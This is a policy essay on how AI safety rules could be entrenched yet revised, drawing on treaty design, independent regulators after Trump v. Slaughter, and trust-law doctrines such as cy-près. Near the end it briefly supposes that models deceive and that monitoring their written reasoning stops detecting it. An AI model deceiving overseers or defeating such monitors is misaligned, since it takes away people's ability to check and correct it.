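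Adjustments can loosen limits as well as tighten them. In 2018, for instance, the members slightly widened the uses that would be permitted for one group of chemicals in the 2020s. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment instead, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The members added HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, this way in 2016. An AI treaty built the same way could update an outdated compute threshold within about a year, but adding a limit on computation used after training might need a new round of ratifications.

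Binding a country that voted no is hard to reconcile with domestic lawmaking. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce as domestic law a later decision by the protocol's members about exemptions for a pesticide. It reasoned partly that doing so would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The members' decision was not an adjustment, but the same objection could arise if foreign governments voted to lower an AI threshold.

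### Antarctica's mining ban after 2048

The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans all mining in Antarctica except for scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Before 2048, lifting it requires the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol entered into force, any of them can demand a review conference.

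The conference could propose lifting the ban if a majority of all parties agreed, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. The change would then need ratification by three-quarters of the countries with a vote at the time, including all of those 26, so any one of the 26 could block it. The ban also could not end until binding rules on whether and how to allow mining were in force.

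A party can leave only if a change adopted at the conference has not taken effect within three years, and it must give two years' notice. If a change adopted in 2048 had not taken effect by 2051, parties could leave in about 2053. The United States wanted this clause so that no single country could keep the ban in force forever.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can revise a number in the treaty within about a year, whereas members of Antarctica's environmental protocol must wait half a century for an easier procedure for changing the mining ban, and even that procedure is very hard. The wait has mattered little so far because mining under the ice would be extremely expensive, but fifty years would be far too long for AI. The requirement to agree on replacement rules before lifting the ban is more useful. An AI treaty could keep a ban on some kind of training until its members had agreed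 on rules for doing it safely.

### What the AI texts provide

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The framework convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no compute threshold and lets them exempt activities that protect national security.

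A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for anything above 10²². Finke assumes a similar limit but proposes a different way to end it.

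| Text | Duration | How members change it | How a country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| European convention | No end date | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approves an amendment, and every party must accept it | Three to four months after giving notice, with no reason required |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Consensus of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China | "Extraordinary events", 12 months' notice, and the surrender or disabling of its AI chips |
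| Proposal by Finke | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | A new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties must agree | Extraordinary events and four months' notice |

The European convention is hard to amend, because any party can block an amendment, but easy to leave, because a party can be out within about four months. It is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), but does not count toward those three because it is not a member state. In late September the EU was still the only party to have ratified (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). Countries that have only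 signed must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but don't yet have to carry out its duties. They already gain some credit for supporting it, according to the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cited by Portfolio.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that left would lose almost its entire AI industry. It would have to give up or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage or bomb the project. Scher and colleagues defend these barriers by arguing that one departure might set off others. But the barriers would also make it unreasonably hard for a majority to correct a mistake, since it would have to dismantle its data centres to do so.

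The same draft is much easier for the Executive Council to change. A technical body could revise the definitions unless the Council vetoed the revision. The Council could also amend the main text without ratification by the other members, who could only make recommendations. Washington and Beijing could raise the threshold quickly, but only if both wanted to.

Finke would put the burden on those who want the limits to continue. If the parties can't agree within five years on conditions for relaxing the limits, they have to agree on an extension or let the agreement end. This keeps later governments from being bound by a forgotten rule, but Finke concedes that developers who expected the limits to expire on a fixed date could prepare for larger training runs. A country that wanted the limits to lapse could also refuse every proposed condition.

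### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are far from such an agreement. They held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each country would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to pass on.

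Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The US had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

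None of these understandings limits how companies train models. Either leader could drop them without notice, so for now they entrench nothing. An incident channel could still make a treaty more likely by helping each side learn whether the other reports honestly.

### Voters who can't amend the rule alone

Diplomats usually negotiate treaties in private, and legislatures then get a finished text that they can do little to change. Amending it later is even harder. If 60% of Americans wanted to raise the threshold in a treaty with China from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, electing a president and a Congress that agreed with them wouldn't be enough. They would also need the consent of China's government, which doesn't face competitive elections.

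Lobbyists may have an advantage in treaty negotiations. The political scientists Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik argued in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that international institutions can strengthen democracy at home, partly by helping governments resist special interests. Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi replied in 2011 that special interests can capture international institutions too. An AI company that expected to lose in Congress, for example, could push for a weak treaty and then argue that stricter national rules would conflict with it.

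The main reply to the democratic objection is that a national majority is also too small a group to decide alone. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. If Congress repealed a safety rule and an American system then helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would probably be people who could not vote for Congress. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that, in principle, everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it. A treaty gives foreigners a little say through their governments.

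This reply works well for dangers that cross borders, such as engineered diseases or AI systems that copy themselves onto foreign computers. It is much weaker for a treaty on how companies check users' ages, since one country's mistake would mostly harm its own citizens. It also counts against an agreement that the United States and China could rewrite by themselves, because almost four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country. Those people may also want the medicines or cheaper services that a training limit would delay.

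A right to withdraw answers part of the objection because it lets a national majority take back control, though with some drawbacks. But in the United States, the president may be able to withdraw against the majority's wishes. Congress could make an AI treaty more democratic and more durable by requiring its own vote before any withdrawal, like the vote Britain's Parliament held in 2017. Whether Congress has the power to require this is still unsettled.

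## Can an independent body protect the rule and stay answerable to voters?

A country can also protect a safety rule without foreign partners, by giving the technical decisions to officials whom politicians can't easily dismiss. The legislature sets the aim in a statute, for example that no developer may release a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. An independent body then chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass. Its members serve long fixed terms, and a president or minister can remove them only for cause, not over a policy disagreement. A later majority can still change the aim or abolish the body by ordinary vote, but it has to do so in public.

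### The central bank model

In Britain, the Treasury sets an inflation target, currently 2%, and a Bank of England committee sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can take control of interest rates in an extreme economic emergency, but its order lapses unless Parliament approves it within 28 days.

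In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff explained why a government might want a central banker who disagrees with it. He was addressing a version of Kydland and Prescott's problem. A government promises low inflation, but once workers have agreed to their wages, it can raise employment by letting prices rise faster than workers expected. Workers foresee this and demand higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

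In a simple version of the model, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, *u* is a random shock, and output relative to its normal level is *y* = π − πᵉ + *u*. The banker minimizes

π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²,

where *k* is how far above normal the banker would like output to be and λ is the weight the banker puts on output. Once people have learned what to expect, inflation averages λ*k* and output is *u*/(1 + λ). If *k* is 4, the results are:

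| Banker's weight on output (λ) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 4% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

A central banker who cares only about inflation eliminates it but does nothing to soften a recession. Rogoff concluded that the best central banker puts less weight on output than the public does, but more than zero. By the same logic, an AI regulator should care more about safety than the average voter does, so that it resists pressure to waive the rules. But if it cared about nothing else, it might block a model that doctors urgently needed in a pandemic.

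In a 1993 article, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation, while Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were among the least independent, averaged about 8%. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment.

The economist Adam Posen argued that central bank independence did not cause low inflation, and that countries with a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation tend to get both. German voters also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence predicted low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where low turnover of governors was a better predictor. Turkey's president replaced three central bank governors between July 2019 and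 March 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. Firing governors can do damage, but a law against it may achieve little if powerful groups don't support the bank.

### Why AI safety has no inflation rate

Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so voters can tell fairly soon whether a central bank is failing. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no such measure. Suppose one regulator keeps the risk at 1% a year and another lets it reach 2%. The first has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, and the second has an 82% chance. After ten years without one, voters would therefore have very little evidence about which regulator they had.

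Substitutes for the missing number can mislead. Reported incidents may rise because companies have become more honest, and test scores go out of date. It is also hard to see when an AI regulator is too strict, because it delays products that nobody has seen yet and its record of no disasters looks like success. By contrast, people notice the unemployment that an overcautious central bank causes.

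Long terms are harder to defend for an AI regulator because no published number can settle whether it is failing. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors on staggered 14-year terms, so one seat should open every two years. If nobody left early, a new president would need six to eight years to appoint a majority. Voters who thought an AI regulator was failing might have to wait just as long for a new majority there.

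### Trump v. Slaughter

Until June 2026, Congress could have modelled a federal AI safety agency on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In that case, the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld this protection for FTC commissioners.

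On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to fire anyone who exercises it on his behalf. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in federal court, and that all three powers are executive. The majority overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

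A strong AI safety agency would need the same powers to write testing requirements, revoke licences and take developers to court. A new president could therefore dismiss its leaders on the first day in office. The dissent lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). Those two are among the existing agencies most similar to an AI safety regulator.

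Roberts argued that the ruling helps democracy because voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. He added that agencies shielded from the president tend to become more subservient to Congress rather than free of politics. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution doesn't specify who may limit removals, so it leaves the question to Congress and the president. More than a dozen presidents had worked with Congress on that basis. She thought some decisions, including those about nuclear energy and chemical hazards, should depend on expertise as well as on who holds office.

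Under the ruling, voters can change an AI agency's leadership at every presidential election, but Congress can no longer make the agency independent by ordinary statute, even if voters want it to. Restoring that power would take a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court, so the ruling is itself hard for a later majority to correct.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, worried that Congress might never have granted agencies such broad authority if it had known that presidents would control them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), he thought Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take that authority back, since a president would probably veto any such bill. If Congress created a licensing agency for AI and a president used it to favour friendly companies, a simple majority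 might be unable to close it.

Congress could try to prevent this by specifying that the agency's powers end if a president fires a member without cause. The Court did not decide whether the FTC's other powers survive the loss of its removal protection, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* points out. Roberts noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck out only the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute in place. An explicit clause might lead to a different result, but a court could see it as unlawfully penalizing the president for using a constitutional power.

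### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. He said she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that "cause" must mean real unfitness for the job, not a president's wish for a "more congenial" replacement.

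The majority upheld the bank's protection because the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also free from presidential control. It did not decide whether Trump may eventually fire Cook, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) notes that she remains vulnerable to further attempts to remove her.

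The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may judge other bodies by whether they have similar founding-era precedents. An AI safety agency would struggle to find such a precedent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should get special treatment.

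The Second Bank's history also shows that protecting officials from dismissal doesn't protect the institution they work for. President Andrew Jackson controlled only five of its 25 directors, but in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter and then easily won re-election.

### What Congress and the states can still do

*Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president, so it doesn't stop a state from protecting its own officials from removal. California's constitution gives members of the Public Utilities Commission six-year terms and lets only the legislature remove them, by a two-thirds vote and for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. A state AI commission could be set up the same way. New York chose a weaker structure for its RAISE Act, placing the new AI office in a department whose head the governor can fire at will. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, has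 some independence without a long term because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. Any of these arrangements would fail if Congress overrode state AI laws, as Leading the Future wants.

Federal judges have life tenure, so Congress could let a court decide whether a developer may release a dangerous model. But judges can act only when somebody brings a case. If only the Justice Department could sue, a president who disliked the rule could tell it not to. Congress could let people who had suffered harm sue too, but that would do little to prevent a first catastrophe.

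Congress could also create a body with no executive power. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. An AI safety board whose members are protected from removal could investigate accidents, publish test results and recommend a new compute threshold, which Congress would then have to enact. The board probably couldn't fine a developer, and it is less clear whether the board could force one to hand over a model for testing.

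The Congressional Research Service describes ways to constrain an agency without protecting its members' jobs. For example, Congress could require a supermajority of commissioners for some decisions, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. But NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that a president can now fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. If relaxing a testing duty or replacing a test that had stopped working took four votes out of five, the three remaining commissioners could do neither. The president could also replace commissioners who insisted on enforcing the duty.

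Private auditors are another possibility. California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in spring 2025, would have the attorney general license private organizations to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would gain a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The attorney general could withdraw a licence if an organization lost its independence from the industry or if its methods became obsolete. The technical requirements could therefore change without a new statute, and an elected official would remain responsible for the people writing them. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on outside auditors to check large frontier developers.

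A federal version would be easier for a president to control, because federal officials would license the auditors. In 2002, Congress tried to insulate a similar overseer when it created a board to supervise the accounting firms that audit public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that double protection in 2010. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably replace the officials who license AI auditors and have the new ones withdraw licences from strict firms.

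### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee comes close to the advisory model. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which almost every member of Parliament who voted supported, sets a long-term target for cutting emissions. The process for reaching it works as follows:

1. The committee recommends a carbon budget, a limit on emissions over five years, well before the period begins.
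2. The government proposes a limit to Parliament and must give its reasons if it departs from the advice.
3. Parliament votes on the limit.
4. The committee reports on progress every year, and the government has to reply.

The UK's Climate Change Committee can't issue orders, but it has had a large influence. In 2019 the government followed its advice and raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, with any remaining emissions balanced by removals. Courts have added some pressure. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets did not satisfy the Climate Change Act. An AI committee could recommend test requirements in the same way. Carbon budgets are set 12 years ahead, which suits power stations better than AI models, so an AI committee would have to work much faster.

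The committee is easy to abolish or weaken. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which would remove the committee's legal basis. Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. Either party could repeal the Act by simple majority if it won an election. A government can also weaken the committee without a vote. After its chair left in June 2023, the committee had only an interim chair for about two years.

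Badenoch's promise is a fair test of the design. Voters can hear the committee's advice and her case against it, then choose. Supporters of entrenchment may find that too risky for AI, but it makes the committee about as answerable to voters as an expert body can be.

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may legitimately give power to officials whom voters can't remove. He set several conditions, and five of them matter most here:

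| Condition | Central bank | AI safety regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a goal and monitor it | An inflation target and monthly figures | It can state a goal, but quiet years prove little |
| Public preferences are fairly stable | Most people dislike inflation | People support safety rules, but few polls ask what they would give up |
| Politicians would be tempted to break a promise | Yes, especially before elections | Yes, especially if a foreign rival pulls ahead |
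| The tools are likely to work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Tests go out of date quickly, and many experts work for developers |
| Officials need not make big choices about values or who gains and loses | Mostly, though large bond purchases have strained this | They might have to weigh delayed medicines against a small chance of disaster |

An AI regulator clearly meets only the third condition. That is a strong reason to want independence, but in Tucker's view it isn't enough. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and better testing wouldn't be enough to meet it. Scientists may one day measure how likely a model is to help with an attack, but they can't tell voters how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research. Gorsuch similarly wrote in *Slaughter* that even expert policymaking almost always involves trade-offs between competing values.

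An independent body with a narrower job would fit the conditions better. If the legislature decided which capability to restrict and how much risk to accept, the body could maintain the tests, check the auditors and adjust a compute threshold within limits. The legislature would still decide questions such as whether to ban a whole kind of training.

### Capture, growth and expertise

Congress meant removal protection for neutral experts, but it can protect other appointees too. Gorsuch's concurrence describes William Humphrey, whose firing led to the 1935 decision, as a former congressman who got his FTC job mainly through party loyalty and perhaps his close links to the lumber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated. An AI company that placed an ally on a protected commission could benefit for years, even after voters elected a president who wanted stricter rules. But without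 removal protection, the company would need to influence only the president.

Dean Ball expects pressure from other industries as well. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, he imagines an agency created to prevent catastrophes, whose staff find few to prevent and want to prove their worth. When AI tutors begin to threaten public schools, teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature ask the agency to investigate the models. The agency finds fault with a developer's safety paperwork, and the legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers. Ball also points out that the version of the bill he discussed let the agency lower the threshold for adapted versions of large models as far as it liked.

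The story is hypothetical, but the incentives are realistic. Removal protection might help the agency resist the unions, but it would not protect the agency's budget, and it would make an overreaching agency harder to control. A statute that limited how far the agency could move a threshold would address Ball's concern more directly. One of his readers replied that having no agency could be worse, because politicians would write broader rules in a panic after the first scandal.

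The body also needs staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers, which can pay them far more. Those who join the body for a few years may be reluctant to anger a future employer. Civil service protections could help long-term staff resist political pressure, but *A President Unbound* notes that Roberts left open whether those protections are constitutional. Private auditors can pay higher salaries, but auditors chosen and paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. A state could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

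## How does trust law revise instructions that have outlived their use?

A plan approved in advance lets a regulator adjust a safety rule only in ways that someone foresaw. In supervising trusts, courts have dealt for centuries with instructions that went wrong in unforeseen ways. The settlor, the person who sets up a trust, has often died by the time the instructions cause trouble.

Courts faced the dead-hand problem early in private law because nobody could repeal a dead landowner's instructions the way Parliament could repeal its own statutes. English families wanted to stop their heirs from selling the land, and whenever judges blocked one legal method, the families' lawyers found another. The judges' lasting answer was the rule against perpetuities, the common-law limit on how far into the future a person may control who owns property. *Reforming the Law* (Jones, 1962) traces the rule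 from the Duke of Norfolk's Case in the 1680s to *Cadell v. Palmer* in 1833. Judges had already been limiting dead owners' control over property for about a century when Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind another.

### A life in being plus 21 years

Under the rule against perpetuities, a gift that depends on a future event is valid only if it is certain to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. A gift vests when it definitely belongs to an identifiable person.

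Suppose a woman's will leaves a fund that pays income to her son Adam for life and then passes to those of his children who reach 21. This gift is valid because Adam is alive when she dies, and within 21 years of his death (with an allowance for pregnancy) each of his children will have either reached 21 or died.

If the will says 25 instead, the gift to the children is void, because Adam might have another child and die when that child is one. The child would not reach 25 until 24 years after his death. The whole gift fails, even for a daughter who was already 20 when her grandmother died.

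*The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) explains the reason for the time limit. Judges thought a father could sensibly decide whether a living son was fit to manage land, but he knew nothing about people not yet born. So they let him control the property during the lives of people he knew, and until the next generation grew up. By the same reasoning, lawmakers could write detailed instructions for the AI models they can examine, and perhaps for the next generation of models, but not for those of 2040.

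The rule against perpetuities was harsh because it struck down gifts that had even a remote chance of vesting too late. In 1947 Pennsylvania told its courts to wait and see what actually happened. Many states later adopted a 90-year waiting period. If a gift still hasn't vested by then, a court rewrites it to stay as close as possible to the donor's plan.

Charitable trusts can last forever. *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* (2008) emphasizes that the rule limits how late a gift may vest. A charity that receives its gift at once can therefore keep the money indefinitely. Courts also tolerate a perpetual charity because it benefits the public and because they can redirect its money if the original purpose fails.

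Many American states have given up the rule for family trusts as well. In 1986 Congress began to tax family wealth in trusts each time it passed to a new generation, but exempted the first $1 million from each donor. An exempt trust could avoid the tax for as long as it lasted, so rich families wanted trusts that never ended. Delaware changed its law expressly to compete for this business. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 538* removed the rule for personal property held in trust, such as shares, and set a limit of 110 years for land held in trust. By 2003 at least seventeen jurisdictions allowed perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts.

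Three states had allowed such trusts before 1986, and hardly anyone had created them. Dukeminier and Krier therefore suspect that states dropped the rule without much thought about its merits, though they concede the rule may already have been outdated. Nevada's constitution forbids perpetuities, so its legislature had to ask voters for permission, which they refused in 2002. Three years later the legislature passed an ordinary statute that lets trusts last 365 years, which some legal scholars consider unconstitutional.

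### Cy-près, step by step

The doctrine of cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", lets a court redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one can no longer sensibly be carried out. The main modern version is section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute published in 2000. Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, calls that section the most important revision of the doctrine since the nineteenth century. By 2022, 36 states and other jurisdictions had adopted some version of the Code, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*.

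A case under section 413 goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone with standing, the legal right to bring the case, asks a court to act. This can be a trustee, the state attorney general, the settlor, or a person with a special interest in the charity.
2. That person shows that the particular charitable purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful.
3. The court considers whether the settlor cared about charity in general or only about this one project. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), an influential summary of American trust law, required a general charitable intention. Under the Code, courts presume one.
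4. The court changes the terms, or gives the property to another charity, in a way that fits the settlor's charitable purposes.

The third step matters to the settlor's relatives. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that, under the older rule, the money usually went back to the estate if nobody could prove a general intention. Heirs therefore had a reason to argue that the settlor cared only about the specific purpose. Settlors can also plan for failure, since Hawaii's version of the section requires a court to follow an alternative that the settlor expressly provided.

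A Massachusetts case shows how a court chooses a substitute purpose. Francis Jackson, who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the state's highest court put the money towards educating former slaves instead of giving it to his heirs.

### Changing only the means

Sometimes a trust's purpose still makes sense but an instruction for pursuing it doesn't. A trust for a school might require the trustees to invest only in railway bonds. A court can remove that requirement and still keep the trust's purpose of supporting the school. Lawyers call this deviation, and section 412 of the Code covers it.

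The court may change the administrative terms, which govern how trustees run the trust, if continuing on the existing terms would be impracticable or wasteful. It may also change who gets what if circumstances arise that the settlor didn't anticipate, as long as the change furthers the trust's purposes. The *Restatement (Second)* was stricter and required proof that obeying the instruction would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes. Showing that a change would leave the beneficiaries better off was not enough.

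### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, near San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to help the needy and serve other charitable purposes in that county. The estate's oil shares were valued at about $11.7 million for tax purposes, but in 1979 Shell bought them for $253 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income and also served four other counties, ended up giving tens of millions of dollars a year to the richest county in the area, according to the foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*.

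The Foundation's own rules let it vary a gift without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984 four members voted to spend some of the money outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The Foundation then asked a court to apply cy-près. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale 1987), it argued that keeping the money in Marin had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient" because other counties needed it more. It didn't claim that Marin had run out of worthy causes.

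To prove inefficiency, the Foundation's staff had to testify against grants they had previously praised, which infuriated the charities that had received them. After nearly six months of trial, the Foundation gave up and resigned as trustee. Some other parties continued the case, and in August 1986 the judge refused the change. He found that Buck had wanted the money spent in Marin however much it was worth. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, slightly more than the tax value of the shares when she died.

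The ruling is weaker legal authority than its fame suggests, because nobody appealed. Dale argues that the Foundation needed an appeal court to broaden the law. The newer word "wasteful" might not have helped the Foundation. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a purpose isn't wasteful just because the money could do more good elsewhere.

Buck's will was more flexible than the fight over it suggested, because it limited where the trustees could spend the money but not who could benefit. The court later considered 21 proposals for major projects to benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. One of the projects it chose became the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, whose discoveries can help people anywhere.

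### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes hung his Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses in a gallery in Merion, outside Philadelphia, and his instructions required them to stay there. He died in 1951. By 2002 the Barnes Foundation was running out of money, and it asked a court for permission to move the collection into the city. Judge Stanley Ott agreed in December 2004. He found that selling other art and property would raise only $20 million, too little to keep the foundation solvent, and called the move "the least drastic modification", according to the Los Angeles Times (2004).

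Ott relied on deviation, so he treated the location as a means of running the gallery rather than part of its purpose, and that choice largely decided the case. Barnes had specified the location and the arrangement of the paintings in great detail, and opponents of the move thought the place was part of what he had created.

The two decisions can be reconciled, because in both cases the court asked whether the trustees could still carry out the donor's plan, not whether someone had since thought of a better one. Buck's instructions still worked, although other uses of the money might have done more good. In the Barnes case, the judge thought that the gallery would fail if it stayed where it was.

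The Barnes decision also shows how interested parties can affect the evidence that a trust's instructions have failed. Three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). The same money might have saved the gallery in Merion. When a citizens' group and the county government tried to reopen the case, Ott ruled in 2008 that neither had standing. According to a critical article in Broad Street Review, he therefore never heard the county's plan to make the gallery solvent in Merion. He again refused to reopen the case in 2011 and ordered the challengers to pay $40,000 in costs the next year, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

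### A safety purpose with replaceable methods

Lawmakers could borrow this approach for AI. Suppose a statute requires developers to detect deception by monitoring a model's written reasoning, and that monitoring stops working. The regulator would present the evidence to a court or an expert panel, which would keep the statute's aim and replace the failed method with the closest one that works. This wouldn't require anyone to have foreseen the problem, and an industry that opposes the whole statute couldn't use the revision to get it repealed.

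The regulator might not want to admit that its method had failed. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a trustee who knows of circumstances that justify a change can have a duty to go to court. Lawmakers could place the same duty on the regulator.

They would also have to decide how much proof to require before changing a rule. Under the test the court applied to the Buck Trust, a compute threshold that burdened dozens of harmless companies might survive, since companies could still obey it and it would still catch some dangerous models. English trust law has a looser test. Since 1958, English courts have been able to approve a change on behalf of children and unborn beneficiaries if it benefits them, even if circumstances haven't changed. A similar test for AI rules would make a bad threshold easier to fix, but it would also give lobbyists more grounds to argue for changes. The Barnes case suggests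 another safeguard, rejecting a developer's claim that a safety method has failed if the developer never funded it properly.

The comparison weakens when citizens disagree about the purpose itself. A judge can ask what Beryl Buck wanted because she was one person. Legislators often vote for the same statute for different reasons, and later citizens may think that the danger was imaginary. A panel that could replace only the methods could not address that objection. If it relied on what the legislators of 2027 had intended, it would give them more control over later citizens.

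A donor also gives away private property, while a legislature imposes duties on people who may have opposed them. When the Buck petition failed, people in neighbouring counties lost only the chance of a gift, whereas a developer subject to a mistaken AI rule loses freedom it would otherwise have had.

Trust law has a further safeguard that an entrenched statute would lack. As Dukeminier and Krier note, citing the legal scholar Susan French, the living can always change the laws that give the dead their power. England did so in 1958 with an ordinary act of Parliament. Judges can safely defer to donors partly because a legislature can correct the whole system. If a constitution protected an AI rule and gave a court sole power to revise its methods, no legislature could correct the court's mistakes with an ordinary act.

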